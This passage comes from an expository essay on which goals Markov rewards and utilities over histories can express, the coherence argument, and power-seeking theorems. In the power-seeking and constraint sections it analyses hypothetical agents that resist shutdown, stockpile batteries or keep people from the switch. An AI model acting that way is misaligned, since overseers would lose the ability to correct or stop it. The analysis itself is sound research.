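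The carpet owner's goal of exactly one cleaning violates the axiom. If the robot is on the floor and has not cleaned yet, she prefers "clean" to "return", by 1 to 0. If another cleaning comes before both, she prefers "clean, return" to "clean, clean", also by 1 to 0. The extra step reverses her preference, so γ would have to be −1. The two-room owner's preference reverses in a similar way, since she wants the hall mopped if the robot has just vacuumed the kitchen and vacuumed if it has just mopped the kitchen. Both owners still have a valid utility over histories. They violate the fifth condition, which the coherence argument does not cover.

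### Earlier versions of the fifth condition

Two earlier papers reached similar formulas from different conditions. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, defined preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy. He assumed these preferences do not depend on what happened before the starting state, and he added three axioms to the usual four. The added axioms require that an agent be indifferent between policies that produce the same process, that it stick to its plans after taking the first step, and that what it does in the very distant future matter less and less.

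These conditions also yield a reward plus a multiplier on the future, but the multiplier can differ from step to step and sometimes exceed 1. To show why a fixed discount is too restrictive, Pitis assigns utilities of 100, 0 and 50 to three endless paths along a cliff. The agent can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back up. If the discount is 0.9 and the rewards give the best choices their correct values, the path worth 100 gets a value of −30 and the path worth 0 gets −20. He proves that no fixed discount below 1 fits all the utilities, even though they satisfy his axioms. Some reward always makes the best policy optimal, but it may rank the other policies in the wrong order.

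Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replaced Pitis's extra conditions with a single one, memorylessness, under which a future that is better than another is still better after any shared past. They reasoned that if the current state contains enough information to predict the future, it should also contain enough to compare futures. That is plausible for many tasks, but a state can be enough for prediction and still omit something the designer cares about, as the two rooms show.

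They also studied two stronger conditions. Additivity lets an agent ignore the known parts of a run and optimize the unknown parts independently. It also reduces the formula to a plain sum of rewards. Path-obliviousness requires that only the starting and final states matter. It suits chess, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics, where judges score the whole routine.

| Source | Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of step t followed by h |
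|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Preferences ignore the past, plus three axioms | r + multiplier × expected utility of the rest; the multiplier may exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) any positive number |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Path-obliviousness | Value of the final state minus value of the first |
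| Bowling and colleagues | Temporal indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |

All three papers start from the four standard axioms and add further assumptions to get a reward that ignores the past. Bowling and colleagues prove that their added axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if the discount can be any positive number, and to additivity if the discount is always 1.

### Putting the past into the state

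The designer can often keep a Markov reward by changing what counts as the state. The two-room robot needs to remember only its last job. "Hall" then becomes two states, "hall after vacuuming" and "hall after mopping", and the kitchen likewise becomes two, plus a starting state in which the robot has not done anything yet. This reward depends only on the current state and action:

| State | Reward for vacuuming | Reward for mopping |
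|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Either room, after vacuuming | 0 | 1 |
| Either room, after mopping | 1 | 0 |

With a discount of 0.9, the two acceptable policies each have a return of 9 and the other two have a return of 0. The equation V12 + V21 = V11 + V22 no longer holds, because the reward for mopping the hall now depends on what happened in the kitchen.

Several of the researchers who discovered the counterexample have since published a repair of this kind. Bowling and colleagues report that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) shows that a simple procedure for constructing states resolves the counterexample. Abel and colleagues attach to the environment a "reward bundle", which is a finite-state machine that keeps track of the parts of the past that the reward depends on. A finite-state machine is a device with a fixed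 number of internal settings that moves from one to another as events occur.

Pitis gives a general recipe for deciding what to remember. Two histories that end in the same place can share a state if the designer would rank the possible continuations the same way after either one. For the carpet owner, the recipe yields the counter that distinguishes zero, one and several cleanings, which makes six states across the two places. But Pitis notes that the recipe can produce uncountably many states even if the original environment had only a few.

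Memory also lets a Markov reward express risk aversion. Suppose an agent earns money without discounting and its designer values the total at its square root. If the state includes the total so far, the reward for each step can be the increase in the square root of that total. Going from 0 to 4 then gives a reward of 2, while going from 4 to 9 gives a reward of only 1, although it brings in more money. Skalse and Abate's proof that Markov reward cannot express risk aversion therefore does not apply to an agent whose state includes its running total.

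No amount of memory lets a scalar reward express some other goals. Such a reward cannot in general put safety strictly first, or judge a heating policy by the worse-off flat's expected return, because each of these preferences violates one of the four axioms and so has no utility over histories. Memory also does not help with an instruction to preserve a way back, as the example of the two buildings with different storeroom doors showed.

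### What the repair costs

The designer must first know which parts of the past to record. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the robot's reward also depends on the past. The missing information is easy to identify here, but a designer who cannot say exactly what she wants may not know which parts of the past matter. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) suggests that, in practice, tasks whose reward depends on the past may be "more the norm" than tasks whose reward does not.

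A program can sometimes learn what to remember. Gaon and Brafman combined standard reinforcement learning algorithms with methods that infer a finite-state machine from examples, and proved that some of the combinations eventually converge to an optimal policy. In the 2020 paper, an agent actively learns such a machine and then uses it to choose its actions. With these methods, the designer doesn't have to specify the memory, but someone or something must still supply the right reward for the examples.

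The state also grows. Suppose a delivery robot has to collect 20 boxes. A record of which boxes it has collected has 2²⁰ possible values, or about a million, for each place the robot could be. If the reward depends only on the number of boxes collected, a counter with 21 values is enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) uses such a counter for uncollected boxes. But if the designer cared which boxes came first, the counter would leave out something she values.

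Finite memory also has a theoretical limit. *Reward Machines* (Icarte et al., 2022) describes rewards produced by a finite-state machine, which can express loops, sequences and conditions such as "after the coffee, go to the office". These machines have the expressive power of regular languages, so they cannot compare two counts that may grow without bound. For example, no such machine can check whether a robot has vacuumed exactly as often as it has mopped if the run can be any length. This matters little in practice because runs are finite and a numerical counter is easy to add.

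Adding states also has a less obvious drawback, which is that it creates new policies. The two-room robot originally had four policies that assign a fixed job to each state. With five states and two jobs, it has 32, including some that start badly and then switch to alternating jobs. The reward in the table preserves the owner's ranking of the original four, but it also ranks policies that her original goal did not mention. Before trusting the reward, she would have to decide whether she agrees with how it ranks them.

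In return, the designer can go back to standard learning methods. *Rewarding Behaviors*, an early paper on rewards that depend on the past, points out that dynamic programming cannot construct policies for such rewards directly. Dynamic programming calculates each state's value from the values of the states that may follow it, so each state must contain everything relevant. Without such states, the designer must in principle search through policies that assign an action to every history.

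### Who has to remember

The memory can be outside the agent. Bowling and colleagues distinguish two readings of Sutton's "received" signal. With subjective goals, the agent has the preferences and can compute the reward from what it observes. With objective goals, a designer has the preferences, observes the world separately, and sends the agent a reward. The designer may see things the agent does not. Their theorem still holds if her preferences over her own observations satisfy the five conditions. She can also apply the discounts herself, so that the agent only has to add up the rewards. For the run in which the cleaning robot leaves the dock and cleans twice, she would send −1, 1.8 and 1.62.

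Suppose the two-room robot can see which room it is in but has no memory, while its owner remembers the robot's last job and sends it the rewards listed in the table. The robot's four policies still have returns of 9, 9, 0 and 0, so she has expressed her whole ranking of the policies, even though her rewards depend on information the robot doesn't have.

The robot may find it harder to learn, because mopping the hall sometimes earns a reward of 1 and sometimes earns nothing, for no reason it can see. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026), in *Commit to the Bit*, point out that most environments in practice either hide part of the state or force the agent to rely on a simplified description of it. They prove that their algorithm, Committed Q-learning, finds the best policy that uses only the current observation, provided that the environment is finite, each state always produces the same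 observation, and a further condition called rewire-robustness holds. But even the best such policy may not be good enough. If the carpet owner's robot can't tell whether it has already cleaned, no reward will enable it to reliably clean exactly once.

The distinction between subjective and objective goals also helps with a complaint about reward. Some defenders of utility functions say that reward is not expressive enough for preferences that seem coherent, such as those of a utilitarian who wants to maximize happiness, and they dislike the implication that an agent can observe its reward. Critics answer that if the reward need not be observable, it can simply be the net happiness at each moment. This answer works for a utilitarian who wants the largest total happiness, but not for one who wants the highest average over everyone who ever lives. Even for the total, there is a worry that relativity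 allows no single division of the universe into moments.

Suppose nine people have lived so far, with an average happiness of 3. Adding a tenth person with a happiness of 5 raises the average to 3.2. If the first nine had an average of 8, adding the same person would lower it to 7.7. The same event should earn +0.2 in one case and −0.3 in the other, so its reward depends on the past. A utility over histories can express this preference for higher average happiness directly. The defenders are right that a reward that ignores the past cannot express their example of a coherent preference, but a Markov reward can if the state includes the number of people so far and their total happiness.

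### What remains of the three arguments

The training argument needs only a single signal that developers find good enough to train on. For goals that depend on the past, developers can compute that signal from a record of the whole run, even if the system being trained sees less. They don't have to specify the relevant memory by hand. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) drops the usual assumption that people judge each step of an agent's behavior independently. Its reward models learn from people's ratings of whole runs and can capture how the value of one step depends on others. So the two-room theorem gives developers a reason to include more of the past in the reward, but not necessarily to stop training on one number. The theorem doesn't settle whether a system trained on that number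 would come to pursue it.

Part of the specification argument's first premise still holds. Every goal that satisfies the four axioms has a matching reward, as long as the reward can depend on history. For many such goals, a modest addition to the state makes the reward Markov. A system that pursues one of these goals as well as possible does maximize an expected return, as Bowling and colleagues suggested in a footnote. But the matching reward is only the utility split across time steps. Anyone who wants to apply the argument to all goals must therefore first show that all goals satisfy the axioms, and can no longer rely on the reward hypothesis to avoid doing so.

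The theorems about memory do not weaken the coherence argument, because its conclusion is not about reward and does not depend on temporal indifference. A capable agent could alternate jobs between rooms, clean a carpet exactly once, or grow more cautious as its winnings accumulate, and still maximize the expected value of a utility over histories. The drawback of this defense is that such a utility may rate histories in any way at all.

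## The case that a utility broad enough to fit every goal predicts little

Knowing only that a machine maximizes some utility over histories is almost useless for predicting its behavior. Such a utility can rate histories in any way at all, so every possible behavior maximizes one, and none is ruled out.

### Any behavior maximizes something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection to the coherence argument, and *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) reconstructs it before replying. For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to each history in which every action is what the agent would do at that point, and 0 to all other histories. The agent always gets 1, the maximum.

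Under the cleaning robot's original rewards, shuttling pointlessly between dock and floor was the worst of the three behaviors compared. But it is perfect under a utility of 1 for "dock, leave, floor, return, dock, leave" and 0 for anything else. Grace gives the example of a creature that lies on the ground twitching. Perhaps it wants exactly this series of twitches, or perhaps it is indifferent between all outcomes, in which case twitching is as good as anything else.

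A world without chance shows most clearly how little such a utility predicts. If an agent knows exactly where each action will lead, the independence and continuity axioms don't apply, because they concern gambles. The other two of the four axioms require only that the agent can rank histories without cycles. It would be very strange if this alone implied that a machine will resist shutdown or seize control.

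The worry that a slightly wrong utility would be disastrous is also weaker when the utility rates each history separately. A slight mistake might then be a single history rated 1 instead of 0, in which the robot cleans one extra time, and a machine could maximize that utility perfectly without doing significant harm. The worry is plausible when the mistake concerns something general, such as whether people's wishes matter.

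### Two replies

Some defenders of the coherence argument reply that it applies only to agents that already have goals about how the world turns out. Its conclusion is that such agents should pursue those goals by maximizing expected utility. On this reading, a twitching robot is not a counterexample, because it has no such goals.

This reply rescues the argument by adding the premise that advanced AI will care about outcomes. The axioms don't imply that premise, so someone still has to show it's true, perhaps by arguing that developers want machines that get results or that training scores systems on results (though what trained systems in fact pursue is a separate question). At least one defender who reads the argument this way also concedes that its conclusion is vacuous without further restrictions on the utility. The two sides agree about the mathematics more than the tone of the dispute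 suggests.

Grace accepts that every behavior fits some utility, but denies that coherence therefore has no effect on behavior. An argument can make a behavior less likely without ruling it out. And whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent some that would fit. She compares two couples in parked cars, one happy to sit there and the other stuck because one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea. Only the second car is likely to drive off once the couple settle their disagreement. A twitching robot whose real preferences conflict likewise has a reason to change them, and changing them will change what it does.

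Grace then guesses where such changes would lead. Suppose a machine treats a red ball as worth anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones. After making its preferences consistent, it would more probably value a red ball at twelve blue ones than come to want the exact series of trades it has been making, or something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. It would want roughly the same things as before, but would pursue them more forcefully because it would waste less.

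She doesn't claim that this makes advanced AI certain to be goal-directed. The pressure may be weak, since humans still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, and it may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences. A machine that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays is also under no internal pressure to stop, because its preferences are odd but coherent. Her prediction therefore depends on what machines value at the start. She expects this to be ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, which is again an assumption about the content of goals that doesn't follow from the axioms.

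### Counting goals

If a goal has to fit a narrow class of rewards, we may learn something about a machine's behavior from knowing that it maximizes one, but the class omits goals that people have. Allowing any utility over histories includes every goal that satisfies the four axioms, but then we learn nothing about the machine's behavior from knowing that it maximizes a utility. A small example shows that the Markov condition, which excluded the two-room goal, is not what made prediction possible.

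A robot makes two choices. First it chooses "off" or "on". If it is on, its second choice takes it to room L or room R. If it is off, it can still signal left or right, but nothing happens.

Suppose nobody knows the robot's goal, so we assign each of the three final states (off, L and R) an independent random utility from the same continuous range. Each state is equally likely to have the highest utility, and two of the three require the robot to be on. "On" is therefore best with probability 2/3.

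We can instead assign the random utilities to the four possible sequences of actions: off-left, off-right, on-left and on-right. Half of these begin with "on", so the probability that the sequence with the highest utility does so falls to 1/2, and we can't predict which the robot will choose. The goal may now be to signal left while switched off, and such goals are as numerous as those that require a working robot.

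If the goal assigns separate utilities to m outcomes after "off" and n after "on", and each utility is independent and random, "on" is best with probability n/(m + n).

The Markov condition can be tested separately. A Markov reward may depend on the action as well as the state, so it may differ between left and right even when the robot is off. If every action in every state gets an independent random reward, the two branches are exactly alike and the probability is 1/2. Now suppose the robot makes three moves between the rooms once it is on, and each sequence of rooms gets a random utility. This utility is generally not Markov, because it can depend on how the robot reached its current room. Yet the probability is 8/9, because there are eight sequences of rooms and only one way of being off.

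| What the random numbers are attached to | Markov? | Chance that "on" is best |
|---|---|---|
| The final state | Yes | 2/3 |
| Each action in each state | Yes | 1/2 |
| Sequences of three rooms, or off | Generally not | 8/9 |
| Whole sequences of actions | Generally not | 1/2 |

The prediction holds again when the goal concerns the state of the world or what the agent observes, rather than the agent's own actions. An agent that values what its camera records can produce many different recordings if it stays on, but only a blank one if it is off. Staying on loses this advantage if the agent's utility may also depend on which buttons it presses. Shah's construction even has a Markov version, because the reward that Skalse and Abate used to make any fixed policy optimal depends only on the current state and action.

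This makes the dilemma less severe. We can drop the Markov condition, which allows goals that depend on the past, and still make a prediction. One such goal is to alternate between vacuuming and mopping, as long as the two jobs leave different traces on the floor. But we must exclude goals about conduct itself, such as never lying whatever the consequences.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general versions of this count. Their agents live in environments with finitely many states, can see the whole state, and follow an optimal policy for a reward that depends on the state alone. Power, in their sense, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by averaging the best achievable return V* over many reward functions R:

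Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front, where γ is the discount, keeps the total from growing without limit as the discount approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a permanent off state has a power of 1/2, its average reward. A state where the agent can stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

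They also had to define "most" reward functions, since there are infinitely many. They group each reward function with every other one that assigns the same values to the states in a different order. One action tends to be optimal over another if, in every such group, at least as many reward functions favor it as favor the other. If the robot's three final states have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them, and "on" is best in four.

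The proof pairs reward functions within a family. Suppose that, after some relabeling of states, everything the agent could do after "off" matches something it could do after "on". If a reward function makes "off" best, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes "on" best. Different functions remain different after the swap, so those that favor "off" cannot outnumber those that favor "on".

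For agents that maximize average reward over the very long run, the same reasoning shows that optimal policies tend to avoid any state the agent could never leave, as long as it could settle in other states instead. Designers often represent shutdown as such a state. In Pac-Man, most reward functions over states make it optimal not to run into the nearest ghost, although few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

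The theorems are far from showing that an AI would take over the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They describe one environment where gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They also note that giving every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight ignores designers' efforts to choose a good one.

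*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It treats a decision-maker as any rule that turns a parameter, such as a reward function, into a choice. The rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some rearrangement of the parameter turns every setting that leads to the first set into one that leads to the second. If n rearrangements do this and no two produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

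An agent that maximizes utility over final states is retargetable in this sense, but so are an agent that picks a final state at random and a simple learner that tries out actions and then repeats the one that seemed best. One of the paper's examples is a rule with no utility at all, which reads a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man into the ghost only if the number is 1. A rule that sends him into the ghost whatever the number is is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

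Turner and Tadepalli also show why it matters whether the parameter concerns actions or outcomes. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player begins on a platform with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If an agent takes whichever first action has the highest reward, it chooses one of the other four at least four times as often as it climbs down. Now suppose that climbing down is the only way to survive. An agent with an arbitrary goal about its first action would then usually die, while one with an arbitrary goal about where it ends up would usually climb down. So although the 2022 theorem doesn't require a maximizer, retargetability predicts that agents will avoid shutdown only if their goals are about outcomes, just as the earlier theorems require a reward on states.

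How easily rewards can redirect an algorithm also depends on its competence. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the game's first room, so no reward for items elsewhere could lead it to them. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, is probably far easier to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli speculate, but do not prove, that more capable training methods will be more retargetable in general. This is plausible, since the point of a general-purpose system is that people can give it different tasks.

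### What the count leaves open

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the counting argument can also support the opposite conclusion. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. With two rooms (n) and ten dream states (m), the formula n/(m + n) gives "on" a probability of only 1/6, so most agents should choose Dreamland. If that is right, designers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If instead a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good way to predict what it would do.

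The second answer is more believable, and it weakens the counting argument without removing the reason for concern. A machine whose goal is to deliver parcels gains nothing from having ten ways to count sheep instead of one. It has a reason to stay on because it must be on to deliver the parcels in the rooms. That reason comes from the content of a goal that people might well give it, and would remain even if most conceivable goals favored shutting down.

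Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the list of things he could do to her, far more rearrangements of his values favor a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Counting rearrangements would help predict what a trained machine will do only if training could easily have given it the rearranged values, and the theorems do not model training.

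Finding power useful is also very different from seizing it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that machines will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. In the theorems, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is just as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales. This is a good reason not to infer disaster from the theorems alone, but it is less reassuring about any particular machine, whose other goals will restrain it only if they include people's welfare and give that welfare enough weight.

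The danger also depends on the surroundings, because power-seeking is a threat when people and machines need the same things. *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* imagines a universe split into two halves, one with a person and one with an AI, where neither learns how things are going in the other's half until the end of time. If the AI can use only what is in its own half, it can gather as much as it likes without taking anything from the person.

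### Agents with no single number to maximize

None of this requires a machine to maximize a scalar reward, or even a utility. Suppose the robot gives each final state a safety score and a comfort score, and uses comfort only to break ties in safety. If it chooses "off", swapping both of off's scores with room L's makes it choose L instead, and the same works for room R. The rule is therefore retargetable, and at least twice as many arrangements of the scores make the robot stay on, in either room, as make it choose "off". This holds even though such a strict priority cannot in general be written as a single reward when choices involve risk.

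What an agent puts first matters more than how many objectives it has. A hospital robot might put safety strictly first and errands second. If safety means that the robot itself never injures anyone, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will do so during a shift, it should accept being switched off no matter how many errands are waiting. If safety means that no patient comes to harm from any cause, and patients are slightly safer with the robot on call, it has a reason to resist being switched off and to acquire spare batteries and, if it can, more robots. Because safety comes strictly first, no number of completed errands could make up for the safety patients would lose if it were switched off.

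Constraints work in a similar way. A courier robot that maximizes deliveries but must obey any shutdown command will stop when told to, however its deliveries are rewarded. It may still stockpile batteries beforehand, or even try to keep people away from the switch, because the constraint only covers commands already given. If the constraint instead limited its energy use, the robot would have no reason to accept shutdown, because it delivers nothing while idle.

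Risk aversion can lead a program either to accept shutdown or to resist it. Suppose a trading program's utility is the square root of the money it ends up with. If it obeys a shutdown order, it is sure to keep $36. If it resists, it has an even chance of ending up with $100 or nothing. Resisting yields $50 on average, so a risk-neutral program would resist. The risk-averse program obeys, because √36 = 6 is more than half of √100, which is 5. Now suppose that staying on guarantees the $36, while shutting down exposes the program to the gamble, because its owner may or may not restart it in time for a profitable trade. The risk-neutral program now accepts shutdown, and the risk-averse one resists.

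## Which rationality axiom each inexpressible goal breaks

A goal that breaks only temporal indifference still has a utility function over histories, so it does not conflict with the coherence argument. A goal that breaks one of the four expected-utility axioms has no such function. An agent that pursued that goal well would be a counterexample to the argument's conclusion, unless capable agents give up such goals.

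Subramani, Williams and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating a goal, including a utility over histories. They point out that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem applies when only finitely many histories are possible. In that case, any complete and transitive ranking of prospects that no utility over histories reproduces must break independence or continuity.

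The table sorts the goals that a Markov reward with a fixed discount cannot express. Calculations marked "worked here" come from no published source.

| Goal | Condition it breaks | Does a utility over histories express it? | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different jobs in two rooms | Temporal indifference | Yes | Bowling and colleagues |
| Exactly one cleaning; highest average happiness | Temporal indifference | Yes | Worked here |
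| Square root of total earnings | Temporal indifference | Yes | Worked here |
| Exponential caution, undiscounted rewards | None, if discounts may vary | Yes | Worked here |
| Exponential caution, discounted rewards | Temporal indifference | Yes | Worked here |
| Comfort of the colder flat in each run | Temporal indifference | Yes | Worked here |
| Expected comfort of the worse-off flat | Independence | No | Worked here |
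| Even exploration, judged by expected visits | Independence | No | Worked here |
| Success with at least a set probability | Independence | No | Worked here |
| Random play as the only best policy | Independence | No | Worked here |
| Mean return minus a variance penalty | Independence | No | Worked here |
| Reward under a cap on expected cost | Independence and continuity | No | Worked here |
| Safety strictly first | Continuity | No, but a list of utilities does | Shakerinava and colleagues |
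| Incomparable values | Completeness | No | Worked here |
| Always being able to return | None, but histories alone do not settle it | Only if outcomes include the environment | Worked here |
| Conduct in a room the agent never enters | None, but histories do not settle it | No | Bowling and colleagues |

### Different jobs in two rooms

The two-room owner's preference about the hall reverses depending on which job was done in the kitchen. If a pair of visits has a utility of 1 when the jobs differ and 0 when they match, mopping the hall is worth 1 more than vacuuming it when the kitchen was vacuumed, and 1 less when the kitchen was mopped.

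Temporal indifference requires each of these differences to equal a discount times the same fixed amount. Discounts cannot be negative, so no choice of discounts satisfies the axiom. Bowling and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

### Safety strictly first

A hospital robot can finish two errands safely, finish one errand safely, or kill a patient. Its owner ranks these outcomes in that order and accepts no risk of a death for the sake of errands. This ranking breaks the continuity axiom, which requires some gamble between two errands and a death to be as good as one errand for certain. No such gamble exists, because any chance of a death makes the gamble worse than one errand, and without that chance the robot finishes two errands for certain, which is better. Shakerinava and colleagues give this proof in general form.

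In the 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms, but not necessarily continuity, has an ordered list of utilities. It compares options by the expected value of the first utility, uses the second only to break ties, and so on down the list. If the list has only one utility, this is ordinary expected-utility maximization.

Shakerinava and colleagues extended Hausner's theorem to sequences of events. If the agent also satisfies temporal indifference with a fixed discount, each utility on the list is a discounted sum of Markov rewards. The hospital owner can therefore satisfy the fifth condition while breaking one of the other four, the reverse of the two-room owner's case.

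A goal that puts safety strictly first conflicts least with the coherence argument, because an agent with that goal still maximizes expected utilities, taking them in order of priority.

### Averages and single runs

The owner of the two flats judges a heating policy by the expected return of whichever flat does worse. Policy A gives upstairs 1 and downstairs 0, and policy B does the reverse. Both score 0, so she is indifferent between them. Independence then requires her to be indifferent between B for certain and an even coin toss between A and B. But the toss gives each flat an expected return of 0.5, so it scores 0.5 and she prefers it to B, which violates independence.

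The conflict arises because she averages over runs before looking for the worse-off flat. Suppose she instead scores each run by its colder flat and then averages the scores. The coin toss leaves one flat cold every time, so it scores 0, just as A and B do. She now has a utility over histories, and all four axioms hold. She breaks only temporal indifference, because after one flat has had an hour of heating, she wants the next hour to go to the other.

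Subramani and colleagues separate goals by whether a nonlinear formula applies to each run or to the averages. A formula that applies to each run can never break the four axioms. They also prove that such formulas can express every utility over histories, using the return from a single Markov reward. For example, suppose vacuuming earns a reward of 1 and mopping earns 2, with a discount of 0.1. The run "vacuum, mop, vacuum" then returns 1 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 1.21. The digits record the whole run, so a function of the return can give that run any utility. They concede that this trick requires more precision than real computers have.

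They also describe a goal that no utility over histories can express, which is to make something happen with at least a certain probability, with no credit for exceeding it. If the threshold is 50%, certain success and a 50% chance of success are equally good. Mixing each evenly with certain failure lowers the chances of success to 50% and 25%, and only the first reaches the threshold. This violates independence, which requires equally good options to remain equally good when each is mixed in the same way with a third.

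The same choice arises when the goal is to explore. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, note that earlier work judged a policy by how often it is expected to visit each state. Suppose a robot should divide its time evenly between a kitchen and a hall. Under the earlier measure, always staying in the kitchen and always staying in the hall get the same poor score. A robot that tosses a coin at the start to choose a room, then stays there forever, gets the best score because its expected visits are even, though it only ever sees one room. Santos and colleagues instead score each run by the visits in that run, so tossing the coin doesn't improve the score.

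Some goals require randomness for its own sake. Under the independence axiom, a mixture of options can never be better than the best option in it. Someone who prefers an equal random mix of rock, paper and scissors to any single move, for reasons other than what it wins, therefore breaks the axiom.

So a verbal description such as "look after the worse-off flat" does not determine which axiom a goal breaks. Many of Skalse and Abate's goals conflict with the four axioms because their definitions use expected returns. A designer who cares instead about what happens in each run can often keep all four axioms, although she still needs a reward that depends on the past.

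### A cap on expected cost

Suppose option A has reward 1 and cost 1, and option B has reward 0 and cost 0. The designer wants to maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost at most 0.4. Any prospect within the cap ranks above any prospect that exceeds it.

| Prospect | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 1 | 1 | No |
| B for certain | 0 | 0 | Yes |
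| A with probability 0.4, otherwise B | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |

The designer prefers B to A because A exceeds the cap. Independence then requires the designer to prefer B to a mixture that gives A 40% of the time and B otherwise. But the mixture respects the cap and earns more than B, so the designer prefers the mixture.

Continuity fails too. The designer ranks the gamble first, B second and A last, so continuity requires some mix of the gamble and A to be exactly as good as B. No such mix exists, because the gamble alone is better than B, and adding any further chance of A raises the expected cost above 0.4, which makes the mix worse than B.

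Bowling and colleagues give their own example, in which two actions, L and R, produce four histories: LL, LR, RL and RR. The agent maximizes one reward while keeping the expected total of a second at or above zero. It prefers an even mix of RL and RR to LL because only the mix satisfies this constraint. When each option is mixed evenly with RR, both satisfy the constraint, and the agent prefers the one containing LL because it earns more of the first reward. This reversal violates independence. Their argument about continuity is less secure because it assumes that RR violates the constraint, while the argument about independence works only if RR satisfies it. The two arguments therefore cannot use the same payoffs.

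They also show that independence implies a condition they call sequential consistency, which they think is much harder to reject. Under this condition, the best way to continue after some history does not depend on what other histories might have happened instead. Constraints on expected cost break this condition too. Suppose a random draw forces the agent to take B 60% of the time and otherwise lets it choose between A and B. Before the draw, the best plan that keeps expected cost within the cap is to choose A whenever there is a choice. Once the agent learns that it can choose, A has an expected cost of 1, which exceeds the same cap.

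A cap on the cost of every single run breaks continuity but not independence if the designer ranks policies first by their chance of exceeding the cap and only then by reward. This ranking breaks continuity because it gives the cap strict priority over reward.

### Caution about risk

Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward cannot express the usual economic formulas for risk aversion, but risk aversion does not in itself violate the four axioms. For example, an agent that values each run at the square root of its return is risk-averse, and that value is a utility over histories.

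Temporal indifference fails because whether the agent prefers a gamble depends on what it has already earned. The trading program that values money at its square root prefers a sure $36 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Once it has $300, it prefers the gamble, because the average of √400 and √300 is about 18.7, while √336 is about 18.3.

One common formula for caution satisfies even the fifth condition. Let G be the undiscounted sum of rewards that are never negative, and let the utility be

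u = 1 − exp(−aG),

where a positive number a sets how cautious the agent is. If the first step t earns r and the rest of the run is h, then

u(t·h) = 1 − exp(−ar) × exp(−aG(h)) = [1 − exp(−ar)] + exp(−ar) × u(h).

This has the form that the Markov reward theorem requires, with a reward of 1 − exp(−ar) and a discount of exp(−ar), which lies between 0 and 1. If exp(−a) is one half, for example, a step that earned 1 now has a reward of 0.5 and a discount of 0.5, and a step that earned 2 has a reward of 0.75 and a discount of 0.25. A run that earns 1 and then 2 is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, which equals 1 − (½)³, the utility of earning 3 in total. Earlier earnings shrink all later differences by the same factor, so they never change which gamble is better.

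This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, in which the original reward and its replacement have the same fixed discount of at least 0.5. The construction above starts from undiscounted rewards and lets the new discount vary from step to step.

Varying the discount is not enough if the original rewards have a discount of their own. With the same a, a sure reward of 1 is worth 0.5 and an even chance of 3 or nothing is worth about 0.44, so the agent takes the sure reward. If a step that earns nothing comes before both, with a discount of 0.5, the sure reward is worth about 0.29 and the gamble about 0.32, so the agent takes the gamble. This reversal breaks temporal indifference. It happens because the delay makes the stakes smaller, and the agent is less cautious about small stakes.

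In this case, the agent needs to know only how much time has passed, not what it has earned. Santos and colleagues use a related formula, the entropic risk measure, which gives a random cost z the value

(1/β) × ln(average of exp(βz)).

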